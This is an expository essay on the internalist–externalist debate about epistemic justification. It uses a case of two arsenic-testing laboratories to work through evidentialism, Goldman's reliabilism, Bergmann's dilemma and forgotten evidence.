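# Internalism and Externalism about Justification, Applied to Evidence and Research Methods

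## What do internalists and externalists about justification disagree about?

In epistemology, internalists and externalists disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, such as her reasons and evidence. Externalists hold that it depends at least partly on something external, above all on whether she formed the belief in a way that reliably leads to the truth. The dispute in its present form dates from the 1970s. It matters for research because a scientist's conclusion rests both on data she can inspect and on methods whose reliability she usually cannot determine from those data. Yet Staley and Cobb (2009), in *Internalist and Externalist Aspects of Justification in Scientific Inquiry*, observed that philosophers of science had given the debate little attention.

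Suppose two laboratories test water from the same well for arsenic. Both use the same assay, in which a reagent turns darker the more arsenic there is. Both get the same reading, well above the legal limit, and both have the same calibration certificate, which records that the assay passed its last check against samples of known strength. Both teams conclude that the water is over the limit, and they are right. But the second laboratory's reagent has degraded since the check. It looks normal, yet it now gives the same high reading for any sample. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether the two teams are equally justified.

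### Justification, truth and knowledge

A belief is justified when someone holds it as she should with respect to truth. This definition leaves "as she should" open because the two sides interpret it differently. But it does distinguish justification from truth, since a lucky guess is true but unjustified, and a justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had good arguments and their colleagues' agreement for a Newtonian physics that Einstein later showed to be wrong.

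The dominant view in the twentieth century was that knowledge is justified true belief, until *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) presented counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it is not knowledge.

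The second laboratory's case resembles a simpler one, in which someone reads the correct time off a stopped clock. The team's conclusion is true, but the arsenic in the well did not affect the reading, so it is hard to maintain that the team knows the water is over the limit. This leaves open whether the team is justified, since Gettier's cases work only if a person can be justified and still lack knowledge.

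Epistemologists also distinguish propositional from doxastic justification. A person has *propositional justification* for a claim when she has good support for it, whether or not she believes it, and *doxastic justification* when she believes it on the basis of that support. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, the football coach Mike Ditka has excellent reasons to think that the Bears will win the Super Bowl (a strong defence, a fine running back) but believes it out of wishful thinking. He has only propositional justification. Whether a belief is based on a reason typically depends on what caused it, and people cannot in general tell this by reflection, so internalists usually state their view as one about propositional justification. The laboratories are alike in this respect, since both teams base their beliefs on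 the readout.

A *defeater* removes justification that a belief would otherwise have. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), you spoon something into your coffee from a bowl marked "sugar", taste salt, and are no longer justified in believing that the bowl holds sugar. Rebutting defeaters are reasons to think the belief false, while undercutting defeaters are reasons to think that the belief's ground does not support it. The second team would have a rebutting defeater if a different assay found no arsenic in the well, and an undercutting one if the supplier told them that the batch of reagent was bad.

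If no such letter has come and nobody on the team knows of the degradation, does it still remove their justification? Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, give the internalist answer with another version of a Gettier case. Smith has excellent reasons to believe that his colleague Jones owns a Ford, but only because Jones is pretending to own one. Someone else in the office does own a Ford, but the pretence keeps Smith from knowing that anyone there does. Feldman and Conee hold that the pretence doesn't weaken Smith's justification until he gets reason to believe that Jones is pretending, and then he loses it. An externalist can agree that Smith loses his justification at that point and still deny that facts affect justification only once they affect the person's mind.

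### Internal duplicates

Clayton Littlejohn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, describes the dispute in terms of internal duplicates, two thinkers who are exactly alike in everything internal to them. Internalists hold that internal duplicates are always justified in the same beliefs, however much their surroundings differ. They say that justification "supervenes" on the internal, meaning that it cannot differ unless something internal does. Externalists deny this, holding that at least one thing that justifies beliefs can differ between duplicates.

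We can use the laboratories to test the claim by representing each team with one analyst and assuming that both analysts see, remember and believe the same things about the assay. The difference that matters is then the state of the reagent, which is outside both their minds.

Because externalism is only a denial, it covers a wide range of theories. A theory that requires both good reasons and a reliable method counts as externalist on this definition, since two people with the same reasons can differ in the reliability of their methods. William Alston called a mixed position of this sort "an internalist externalism". Some authors reserve the phrase "pure externalism" for accounts with no internal conditions. An externalist can therefore hold that reasons matter to justification, and an objection to pure externalism may not apply to a mixed view. An externalist could also think that duplicates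 sometimes differ in justification but that these two analysts do not.

Not everyone accepts this way of drawing the distinction. In *Notes to Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, Littlejohn (2025) mentions Juan Comesaña's rival characterisation and Brie Gertler's argument that philosophers lack a good understanding of the notion of the internal. Staley and Cobb found they had to redefine the terms of the debate before applying them to science, where they think justification has both internalist and externalist features.

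Internalists disagree about what "internal" means. *Access internalists* count whatever the believer can become aware of by reflection as internal. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, calls this the most common form. *Mentalists*, such as Feldman and Conee, count the believer's mental states as internal, so that any two people exactly alike mentally are justified in the same beliefs to the same extent. On both accounts, the calibration certificate, a sheet of paper in a drawer, is external, while the analyst's memory of having read it is internal. That memory would be the same if the certificate were a forgery.

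Access internalism and mentalism disagree about mental states that reflection cannot reach. Suppose that one analyst skimmed a warning about the reagent months ago, and that she still has the memory but cannot recall it, however hard she tries. A mentalist can count the memory, because mentalism allows stored states as well as conscious ones to bear on justification, but an access internalist has to leave it out. Access internalists also disagree among themselves about how much the believer must be able to reach. The modest version requires only that the analyst can identify her grounds by reflection, for example that she saw this number and remembers that certificate. Roderick Chisholm also required that she can work out by reflection whether those grounds are enough.

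Each version of internalism faces a difficulty. Richard Fumerton and others suspect that "having access to a fact" just means "knowing whether it obtains". If so, a theory that explains justification by access, and knowledge by justification, is circular. Mentalism avoids that circle but has to say which mental states count. Timothy Williamson and others hold that knowing is itself a mental state. On that view, if the first analyst knows that the water is over the limit and the second does not, they are not mental duplicates, and mentalism implies nothing about how their justification compares. Most mentalists therefore exclude states, such as knowing, that a person can be in only if what she believes is true.

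### A separate dispute about knowledge

David Armstrong introduced the word "externalism" in print in 1973, in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, as a label for theories of knowledge. He applied it to accounts on which a true belief is knowledge because a "natural relation" holds between the belief and the situation that makes it true (Hilary Kornblith quotes the passage in a discussion reproduced in the Information Philosopher's *Hilary Kornblith*). These theories seemed to do without justification, at least in the traditional sense of being able to argue for what one believes. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed keeping the requirement of justification but identifying justified belief with reliably produced belief. By 1980 the debate was as much about justification as about knowledge. That year, in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge*, Laurence BonJour objected that externalist theories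 imply a person could be justified while having no reasons from her own point of view.

The disputes about knowledge and justification are still separate. Someone who thinks that knowledge does not require justification can be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification. The duplicates test also suits justification much better than knowledge. If the second laboratory's sample had come from a clean well, its team would have believed something false and so could not have known it. An internalist about justification can easily accept that.

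### Beliefs, inferences and methods

In research, people ask whether a conclusion is justified, and also whether an inference was legitimate or a method sound. "Justified" can apply to all of these. At the laboratories the belief is that the water is over the limit, the inference runs from the number on the display to that belief, and the method is the assay. (A method is a learned procedure, such as an assay or a statistical test. A process is any way in which beliefs come about, including unlearned ones such as vision.)

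In *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods*, Schechter counts perception and rules of inference among "belief-forming methods". On this account, a thinker is justified in using a method when, other things being equal, applying it to justified inputs gives her a justified belief, and the belief is justified because she formed it that way. A belief's justification therefore depends on both the method and the inputs, and a justified method does not guarantee a justified belief. For example, an analyst may run an excellent assay on a bottle she has reason to think someone has swapped, or use a sound method on a sound sample and then misplace a decimal point when converting the reading into a concentration. Conversely, a team that relies on independent evidence of arsenic can be justified in believing it is present even if the assay is worthless.

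So a person could be an internalist about one of these and an externalist about another. Schechter finds it very attractive to say that a thinker is justified in relying on a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, only if she has an independently justified belief that it is reliable. Both laboratories appear to meet this condition, since each team has read its certificate. But the condition is only a necessary one, so it leaves open whether the instrument must also be reliable. Schechter resists extending it to every method, since we could not have such a belief about all our most basic ways of reasoning before using them.

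### Verdicts on the two laboratories

Internalists hold that the two teams are equally justified. Access internalists think so because both teams could find the same grounds by reflection, and mentalists because the analysts' relevant mental states are the same. Evidentialists, who think that what one is justified in believing depends only on the evidence one has, will agree if the evidence is what the analysts saw and remember. All of them can accept that the second team lacks knowledge and that its assay is useless. But they deny that this makes the team's conclusion less justified before someone there has reason to suspect the reagent.

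Externalists usually say that only the first team is justified. Process reliabilists, for example, hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process or method produced it, and the second team's assay would have reported arsenic even in distilled water. Externalists can accept that the second team's analyst did nothing wrong by saying that she has an excuse. Someone can be blameless for an unjustified belief, much as a person can break a rule through no fault of her own. Internalists tend to find this evasive. Stewart Cohen argued in 1984 that "reasonable" and "rational" are virtually synonyms for "justified", and that if reliabilists use "justified" to mean something else, they leave out the important notion. Some philosophers infer that the two sides are describing different properties, each worth having, but in that case they may never have disagreed much.

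Externalists do not all reach the usual verdict, and those who do may have different reasons. An externalist who judges the assay by how it performs in normal use, with reagents in good condition, may find both teams justified. Someone who holds a hybrid view will find the second team unjustified because its assay was unreliable, but would also find a third laboratory unjustified if its reagent was fresh but its staff had no certificate or other reason to trust the assay. A pure reliabilist would consider that third laboratory justified.

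## Why think that reasons and evidence justify belief?

Internalists judge the two laboratory teams equally justified because they think that reasons and evidence justify beliefs, and the teams have the same reasons and evidence. The idea has everyday appeal. Someone who says that a company's shares will collapse tomorrow ought to have a reason, and repeating the claim doesn't supply one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this demand to Socrates and Descartes, and also gives an early externalist reply from Armstrong. A correct definition of an albino may be useless for finding albinos. Likewise, what we use to tell whether a belief is justified may differ from what makes it justified. Internalists therefore need more than the observation that people defend their beliefs by citing reasons.

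### Evidentialism

The best-known theory of this kind is evidentialism. Feldman and Conee (1985) hold in *Evidentialism* that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence she has then. Seeing a green lawn in daylight justifies believing that something green is there, and tasting sugar justifies disbelieving that sugar is sour. Nobody has evidence that favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd one, so we should suspend judgment about which it is.

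How the theory applies depends on what evidence is, what it takes to have it, and what "fit" means. Feldman and Conee count experiences as evidence along with beliefs. Goldman objected that a train passenger who wakes with his eyes shut could get evidence about the landscape just by opening them, yet he isn't justified in any beliefs about it. Feldman and Conee agree that he isn't justified, and answer that he could acquire evidence but doesn't yet have it, whereas a memory is evidence already stored. By the same reasoning, an analyst who has never read the calibration certificate in her drawer doesn't have it as evidence, even if she could easily open the drawer. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists three proposals for what fit requires: the evidence must entail the belief, make it probable, or be best explained by it. Two evidentialists who accept different proposals could reach different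 verdicts about the same experiment.

The definition leaves out how a person got her evidence. Kornblith describes a headstrong young physicist who is so absorbed in his own success that he fails to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he took in nothing, his evidence and his justification are unchanged. They regard his conduct as a defect of character.

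A person can also have good evidence and make no use of it, like Ditka, who believes out of wishful thinking that the Bears will win. Feldman and Conee call such a belief justified but not *well-founded*, which is their term for doxastic justification. For a belief to be well-founded,

1. it must fit the person's evidence;
2. she must base it on some part of her evidence that it fits; and
3. she must have no more inclusive body of evidence that it doesn't fit.

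The third condition stops people from ignoring defeaters, such as a supplier's letter about a bad batch of reagent.

These conditions may still be too weak. In *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology*, Ram Neta discusses two basketball followers, Ponens and Lacy. Both know that the Spurs will play the Pistons and that the Spurs will win if they do, and both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens reasons in the ordinary way, but Lacy follows a rule that would let him infer anything from any two premises. They base the same conclusion on the same excellent evidence, yet only Ponens justifiably believes it. Goldman's theory explains the difference, since only Ponens used a reliable process. Evidentialists could say instead that Lacy doesn't appreciate how his evidence supports the conclusion. Feldman and Conee suggest that appreciating the evidence is what makes basing valuable, but they don't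 analyse this appreciation. The case doesn't threaten internalism about propositional justification, because both have the same support for the claim.

### From evidentialism to internalism

Evidentialism implies internalism only with the help of a second premise, as Littlejohn explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. Two people with the same total evidence are justified in the same beliefs (evidentialism).
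2. Internal duplicates have the same total evidence (internalism about evidence).
3. So internal duplicates are justified in the same beliefs.

Some philosophers reject evidentialism because they think we know some things, such as what we are doing, without evidence. One can also accept evidentialism but reject internalism about evidence. If the fact that arsenic darkened the reagent can be evidence, the first team may have that evidence, but the second can't, because its reagent would have darkened with or without arsenic. Williamson, who identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, is an externalist about evidence. Many internalists respond that evidence consists of mental states, such as the experience of seeing the reading. But evidence then looks unlike the premises people reason from, which are claims such as "the reading was high".

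Feldman and Conee also used pairs of cases to argue for internalism without assuming evidentialism. In one, Bob and Ray both believe that today is very warm because they have read a forecast. When Bob steps outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. In another, an expert and a novice get the same look at a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is one, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like. In each pair, the difference in justification comes with a mental difference between the two people. Feldman and Conee generalise that outside facts affect justification only by affecting what is in a person's mind, though they grant that they have not proved this.

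The pairs support internalism less than they seem to, because someone who requires both reasons and a reliable method can agree about Bob and Ray and about the bird watchers. Internalists need a case in which a belief is justified even though its source is unreliable. Feldman and Conee offer one, a brain in a vat whose captors have given it a vivid false memory of breakfast, and they count its belief about breakfast as well justified. But many externalists would dispute that verdict, just as they dispute the internalist verdict on the second laboratory.

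### Duty, responsibility and guidance

An older line of argument treats justification as a matter of doing one's duty as a thinker. Descartes and Locke both connected proper belief with duty in this way. The argument from duty runs:

1. If internal duplicates form the same beliefs in the same ways, they do equally well by their epistemic duties.
2. A person is justified in believing something when she can believe it without failing in those duties.
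3. So internal duplicates are justified in the same beliefs.

Alston objected to explaining justification by duty, arguing that duties require control and people don't choose their beliefs. Feldman and Conee answer that we can assess beliefs nobody chose. A person who sees that the lights are on is justified in believing it, even though she can't help believing it. If an uncontrollable craving for attention makes a paranoid man believe that someone is spying on him, his belief is unjustified. Feldman and Conee compare epistemic standards to a teacher's standard for an A, which most of the class may be unable to meet. This is a good defence of evidentialism, but it doesn't save the duty-based argument, because a standard that people can't help missing isn't much like a duty. By 2001 Feldman and Conee rejected arguments for internalism that analyse justification in terms of duty.

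Externalists can also accept talk of duty but deny that duplicates always fulfill their duties equally well. Suppose one person injures an attacker and another injures someone who only looked like an attacker. Legal philosophers disagree about whether the second person was justified or merely had an excuse. If duties about how to act can depend on facts outside the mind, duties about what to believe may too.

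The argument from responsibility replaces the first premise with one about blame:

1. If internal duplicates form the same beliefs in the same ways, either both are blameless or neither is.
2. Someone who is blameless for a belief has not failed in her epistemic duties by forming it.
3. A person is justified in believing something when she can believe it without failing in those duties.
4. So internal duplicates are justified in the same beliefs.

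The usual reply is that a blameless person may have only an excuse, not a justified belief, as externalists say of the second analyst. The paranoid man is an especially good example because he comes from evidentialists themselves. Feldman and Conee say that he doesn't deserve blame, because he can't control the desire behind his belief, but that the belief is still unjustified. The physicist is the reverse case. He is open to criticism for how he behaved, but on their view his belief is still justified. Evidentialists who accept both verdicts can't equate justification with freedom from blame. Greco (1990), in *Internalism and epistemically responsible belief*, kept the link with responsibility but drew a narrower conclusion, roughly that a belief is justified if it arises from using correct rules of reasoning.

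A third argument appeals to guidance. Carl Ginet and Michael Huemer have defended versions of it:

1. If a person ought to take different attitudes in two situations, she must be able to tell the situations apart.
2. Nobody can tell apart two situations in which everything internal to her is the same.
3. So what she ought to believe, and is justified in believing, is the same in both.

This argument fits the laboratories well. "Don't trust the assay if the reagent has degraded" is sound advice, but the second analyst can't follow it because everything looks to her as it would if the reagent were fresh.

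Goldman responded by distinguishing assessing a belief from advising the believer. His reliabilism specifies what would make someone's existing belief justified, and "is not a rule or prescription for choosing beliefs", as he said in *The Internalist Conception of Justification*. Goldman (1999), in *Internalism Exposed*, went further, arguing that internalism doesn't follow even if justification is a matter of duties that guide us. Neta disputes this in *Access Internalism and the Guidance Deontological Conception of Justification*, arguing that anyone who accepts that conception of justification must also accept access internalism.

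Williamson's objection is more damaging, because it applies to internal conditions as well. He imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. The change from one moment to the next is too small for her to notice. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a moment later, because knowledge needs a margin for error and she can hardly tell the two moments apart. If she can also know that she feels cold whenever she does, then she must feel cold at every moment from dawn through noon, which contradicts the fact that she feels hot by noon. Williamson concludes that she sometimes feels cold without being able to know it. The same reasoning applies to nearly any mental state that can fade gradually, including how confident someone is or how strongly her evidence strikes her.

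Philosophers still argue about whether knowledge needs such a margin. But if Williamson is right, a person will sometimes be unable to tell whether she is following even a rule such as "believe what fits your experience". Internalists can still say that we usually know our own experiences better than the state of a reagent, but that is only a difference of degree, and it may not always hold. A chemist who has just run a control sample may know more about her reagent than about why she trusts a colleague.

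### Phenomenal conservatism

Huemer's own theory, phenomenal conservatism, is the most permissive form of internalism. *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Subject's Perspective Objection* (Gage 2015) discusses the formulation that if something seems true to a person and she has no defeaters, she has at least some justification for believing it. A *seeming* is an experience that presents a claim as true. It differs from a belief because something can still seem true to a person who has learned that it is false.

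The theory is permissive because a seeming needs no support. The person's seemings don't have to be reliable, and she doesn't have to show that they are. Suppose the bird strikes the novice as a woodpecker, although he has never learned what woodpeckers look like. If he has no defeaters, phenomenal conservatives must grant him some justification, though perhaps very little. Huemer's main argument is that the alternatives are self-defeating. He says people reject the principle because it seems false to them, so if seemings can't justify beliefs, their rejection isn't justified.

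Critics think the principle makes justification too easy to get. Wishful thinking can affect how things seem, so a researcher who badly wants a faint band to show up on a gel may come to see one. If she doesn't suspect that her hopes are influencing her, her seeming counts in favour of the belief just as a careful observer's would. Phenomenal conservatives can reply that most researchers know about this danger and so have a defeater, but someone who had never heard of wishful thinking would not.

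### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann's *A Dilemma for Internalism* is an argument against any theory on which a justified believer must be aware of something that contributes to her justification. Internalists usually motivate this requirement by saying that otherwise a belief would be, from the believer's own perspective, no better than a hunch. (BonJour's example was a reliable clairvoyant with no reason to trust his power.) Bergmann argues:

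1. Internalists require awareness, actual or potential, of something that contributes to the belief's justification.
2. This awareness is either strong, meaning that the believer conceives of the thing as relevant to the belief's truth or justification, or weak, meaning that she need not.
3. If it is strong, the requirement starts a regress, and nobody is justified in believing anything.
4. If it is weak, a belief can meet the requirement and still be no better than a hunch from the believer's perspective, so the requirement loses its main motivation.
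5. Either way, we should not be internalists.

The analyst at the first laboratory illustrates the regress. She believes that the water is over the limit, and she is aware of the reading. Strong awareness also requires her to believe that the reading bears on how much arsenic there is, and this second belief helps only if it is justified. To justify it, she must be aware of something that supports it and justifiably believe that it does, and so on without end. According to Bergmann, requiring only that she *could* form each belief makes little difference, because the beliefs would soon become too complicated for anyone to hold.

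Weak awareness requires only that she is aware of the reading. A visitor who sees the same number but has no idea that it concerns arsenic also meets that condition. If he comes to believe that the water is over the limit, seeing the number doesn't make his belief any less of a hunch.

Internalists have answered almost every step. Thomas Crisp, as Gage reports, denies that the beliefs in the regress keep getting more complicated, so people may be able to form any of them. Mentalists such as Feldman and Conee reject the awareness requirement. They think that having the right evidence can be enough, without any belief about what justifies what. Their expert bird watcher does need to know what woodpeckers look like, and the analyst needs to know that a darker reagent means more arsenic, which the visitor doesn't know. But this is information about birds and chemistry, not about justification.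 Feldman and Conee can stop the regress by adding that some links, such as the one from "p and q" to "p", are so simple that nobody needs further evidence for them. This seems to be the best answer for research, where people nearly always have to learn the link between data and conclusion. But mentalists who accept it can no longer object to externalism on the grounds that a believer must be aware of what supports her belief.

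Other internalists want to keep that complaint and look for a kind of awareness that avoids both problems. John DePoe, in *Bergmann's Dilemma and Internalism's Escape* (2012), appeals to direct acquaintance, in which a fact such as one's own pain is simply present to the mind. Fumerton, who also defends acquaintance, reviewed *Justification Without Awareness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and restates Bergmann's worry that a person might be acquainted with the fact that makes her belief true without realising that it does so.

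Phenomenal conservatives say that weak awareness is enough when its object is a seeming. Bergmann's counterexample is a person who believes something that seems true to him, but for a silly reason, as someone with real symptoms might believe he is having a heart attack because he has just heard a song of that name. Gage replies that such a person doesn't base his belief on the seeming, so no internalist should call it justified. McAllister, in *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism*, adds that having a seeming already means feeling aware of a truth, without applying any concept that would itself need justifying. Several critics doubt that a strong impression would improve the clairvoyant's position. McAllister thinks they are picturing a normal adult, who has plenty of reasons to distrust such an impression. This answer is most convincing for simple perception. But the arsenic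 reading seems to indicate contaminated water only to someone with training, and her justification seems to come from what she learned, not from the feeling.

### Forgotten evidence

Internalists usually consider only what is internal to a person now, but people forget where they learned things. In a two-person version of Goldman's example, Sally and Sam both believe that broccoli is healthy. Sally read this last year in the science section of the *New York Times*, while Sam read it in a tabloid he had reason to distrust. Both have permanently forgotten their source, neither has come across anything on the subject since, and they are now mentally alike in every way that matters.

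Sally's case raises the first difficulty, because she still seems justified even though her original evidence is gone. Feldman and Conee suggest that the recollection itself, which may be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence, could justify her now. So could other things she remembers, for instance that people generally say vegetables are healthy and that her memory for such facts is good. They doubt that she would be justified without any of this.

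But Sam has all of it too. Goldman argues that if it justifies Sally's belief, it must also justify Sam's. Yet Sam's belief came from a bad source, and Goldman holds that it surely isn't justified, since Sam doesn't know that broccoli is healthy. Feldman and Conee accept that Sam's belief is justified and deny that his lack of knowledge shows otherwise. They treat him as a Gettier case because he reasonably thinks he learned the fact from a decent source but is right about broccoli by luck.

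This implies that Sam became justified by forgetting something, which sounds odd. Feldman and Conee explain that he forgot a defeater. He knows that he is usually careful about sources, so he has some reason to trust whatever he remembers, and his memory of the tabloid used to cancel that reason. They support this with a variation in which one person remembers that broccoli is healthy and that peas are too. The first belief came from the tabloid and the second from the newspaper, but she has forgotten both sources. It would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

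The variation is persuasive about what she should do now, but externalists can grant that and still say that one of her two beliefs has a flaw she can't detect. Swinburne (2011) calls a belief *synchronically* justified if the person has good grounds for it at the time, and *diachronically* justified if it also results from proper past practice, such as adequate investigation. Sam's belief is justified only synchronically. Researchers are often in his position or Sally's, because they use conversion factors and boiling points whose sources they can't recall. A written reference lets them recover the source and find out whose position they are in.

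## Why think that reliable processes justify belief?

Sally and Sam now have the same grounds for believing that broccoli is healthy. If only Sally's belief is justified, something other than those grounds must explain why. For externalists, the obvious explanation is that Sally got her belief from a source that is usually right and Sam didn't. Reliabilists think that justification in general depends on how reliable a belief's source is, whether or not the believer can tell how reliable it is.

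### The connection to truth

One argument for this view starts from the reason people want justified beliefs at all, which is presumably that they want true ones. Internalists can agree. BonJour wrote in 1985, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that justification would be "irrelevant to our main cognitive goal" if it didn't substantially improve our chances of finding the truth. From there externalists argue:

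1. What justifies a belief makes it objectively more likely to be true.
2. Whether something makes a belief objectively more likely to be true depends on the world as well as on the believer's mind.
3. So whether a belief is justified depends partly on the world outside the believer's mind.

The laboratories illustrate the second premise. A dark reagent makes it likely that the water contains arsenic only if the reagent still responds to arsenic, and reflecting on the colour cannot show whether it does.

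Internalists mostly resist the first premise. They can say that good evidence makes a belief probable in the sense that the evidence strongly supports it, not in the sense that beliefs like it usually turn out true. In that sense the second team's evidence makes their conclusion probable even though their assay is useless. Externalists may then ask why anyone should care about this kind of probability if it didn't lead to more true beliefs. That's a fair question, but reliabilists have a problem too. If a reliable process is good only because it yields true beliefs, it is hard to see why a true belief is any better for having come from one. Linda Zagzebski compares such a belief to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having been made by a reliable machine.

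Externalists also point out that justification is supposed to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess, which seems to require a real link to the truth. Gettier's cases weaken this argument. In them, Smith's belief is justified but true only by luck, so knowledge needs a further condition to rule out luck, and that condition might provide the whole link to the truth.

### Goldman's 1979 theory

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) relied on a different argument, that reliability best explains which beliefs people already count as justified. He wanted an explanation that didn't mention evidence or good grounds, which are too close to justification to explain it, so he used only terms such as "true", "causes" and "frequency".

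Goldman began with older proposals, which he thought all failed for the same reason. One was that a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. He imagines Humperdink, who is learning logic from an incompetent teacher, Elmer Fraud. Fraud teaches that any statement joining at least forty claims with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink comes across such a statement, whose seventh claim is "I exist", and believes it because of Fraud's rule, without noticing what the seventh claim implies. He can't be wrong, since he has to exist in order to believe anything, and one true claim makes the whole statement true. But his belief isn't justified, because he reached it in a bad way.

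So the cause of a belief matters, and Goldman asked what the good causes have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, which are often false, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning produce justified beliefs, which are mostly true. Beliefs are also better justified when the process behind them is more reliable. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and a belief about a population is better justified by a random sample than by a biased one. Evidentialists can reply that the closer view and the random sample provide better evidence. If Goldman has an advantage, it is that he can explain why that evidence is better, which is that beliefs based on it are more likely to be true.

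In this theory, a process is a general way of turning inputs into beliefs, not a single event, because only a general type can be right 80% of the time. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman didn't specify exactly how reliable a process must be, but he didn't require perfection, so a justified belief can be false. He also left open whether "tends" refers to a process's actual record or to how it would perform in other realistic situations.

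Vision is reliable in this sense, but reasoning needs different treatment. Even flawless reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, and memory can't make a belief true if it was false to begin with. Goldman therefore called a process *conditionally reliable* when a sufficient share of its output beliefs are true given that its input beliefs are true. The core of the theory is then:

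1. If a belief results directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, it is justified.
2. If a belief results directly from a process that does take beliefs as input, the process is at least conditionally reliable, and those input beliefs are justified, then the resulting belief is justified.

A final clause adds that no other beliefs are justified. We apply the second clause by asking whether the input beliefs were justified, then whether *their* inputs were, and so on back to processes such as vision that don't start from beliefs.

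Suppose the analyst at the first laboratory looks at the display and comes to believe that it reads 42 micrograms per litre. Vision produced this belief and vision is reliable, so the first clause applies. She also remembers that the legal limit is 10. Memory is conditionally reliable, and her belief was justified when she first read the regulation, so the second clause applies. She has concluded from the certificate that the assay is accurate, and we can suppose that this belief is justified in a similar way. She infers that the water is over the limit. The inference is conditionally reliable and its inputs are justified, so her conclusion is justified.

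If she had originally guessed the limit, the chain would break at that point and her conclusion would be unjustified, however well she reasoned from there. Goldman acknowledged that someone who reasons impeccably from unjustified beliefs has done as well as we could expect given where she started. But he thought that knowledge requires the whole history of a belief to be sound. The analyst doesn't have to know that any of these processes is reliable. (Whether she could then use her eyesight to show that her eyesight is reliable is a further problem, called bootstrapping.)

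The second analyst is a hard case for the theory. She reads the display, remembers the limit and draws the inference just as the first analyst does. Her belief that the assay is accurate is false, but people who trust a recent calibration certificate are mostly right, so a reliable process seems to have produced that belief too. If so, the two clauses imply that her conclusion is justified, though externalists usually say it isn't. They imply this because Goldman, "with some hesitation", counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as parts of a process, and the reagent is outside it. To reach the usual externalist verdict, a reliabilist has to count the assay itself as part of the process and then decide whether to consider its performance with all reagents or only with this batch. This is an instance of the generality problem, which Goldman noticed in 1979 but did not solve.

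Long chains raise another difficulty, which Goldman mentions in a note. Suppose a chain has seven independent steps, each of which preserves truth nine times out of ten, and a mistake at any step makes the final belief false. The probability that the final belief is true is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Every step may satisfy the clauses even though the conclusion is more likely false than true. Goldman replied that our ordinary notion of justification developed without anyone noticing this problem, and that he was only describing that notion. His reply doesn't help researchers, whose conclusions often come at the end of long chains of measurement, conversion and inference. They would do better to require that the whole chain be reliable, and Goldman allowed that someone might strengthen the theory in some such way.

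The theory so far also doesn't account for defeaters. Suppose a man's parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that year. They have made the story up, but he has excellent reason to trust them. He ignores them and keeps believing what he remembers. His memories are genuine, so the two clauses imply that his beliefs are justified, but intuitively they aren't.

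Goldman considered requiring that the believer also believe, through a reliable process, that his first belief is reliably produced. He rejected this because animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, and he thought they can have justified beliefs. Instead he required that the believer have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that, if he had used it as well, would have led him not to hold the belief. The man fails this condition because he could have thought through what his parents told him, and he would then have stopped trusting those memories. An analyst who reads the supplier's letter about a bad batch and carries on regardless fails it in the same way.

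What the condition requires depends largely on what counts as available. Goldman had in mind recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, and he thought it implausible that people must always gather new evidence. An analyst who leaves the letter unopened on her desk may therefore satisfy the condition, and she would also keep her justification on Feldman and Conee's view.

### Rules, processes and methods

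Goldman revised the theory in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), holding that a belief is justified if a right system of justification rules, or J-rules, permits it and nothing undermines that permission. These rules permit processes, not just steps from some beliefs to others. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, explains why with Goldman's example of Claude, who believes premises that entail a conclusion but accepts the conclusion on a hunch. A rule that permitted the step from those premises to that conclusion would wrongly permit what Claude did.

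A system of rules is right because of its truth ratio, the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs that the permitted processes produce. This resembles rule consequentialism in ethics, where an act is right if it follows rules that have good consequences. An externalist could therefore adopt rules that look internalist. A rule might mention only the believer's experiences ("if you seem to see a high reading, believe that the reading is high"), but it would belong to the right system only because following it usually leads to true beliefs.

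Goldman tentatively proposed one minimum ratio for all processes, somewhere above 0.5. Alston thinks this is a mistake. We don't expect memories of early childhood to be as accurate as sight of an object in front of us in good light. If someone's sight were only as accurate as those memories, we might call her visual beliefs unjustified, yet people can surely have justified beliefs about their childhoods. Alston would keep an absolute minimum but set higher standards for processes that can meet them. This seems right for research too. A ratio that would be impressive for diagnosing the cause of an outbreak would be far too low for a thermometer.

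The 1986 theory also separates unlearned processes, such as vision, from learned methods, such as an assay. Goldman dealt with processes first because people need them to learn and apply any method. A method justifies beliefs only if it is reliable and the person using it acquired it in a suitable way.

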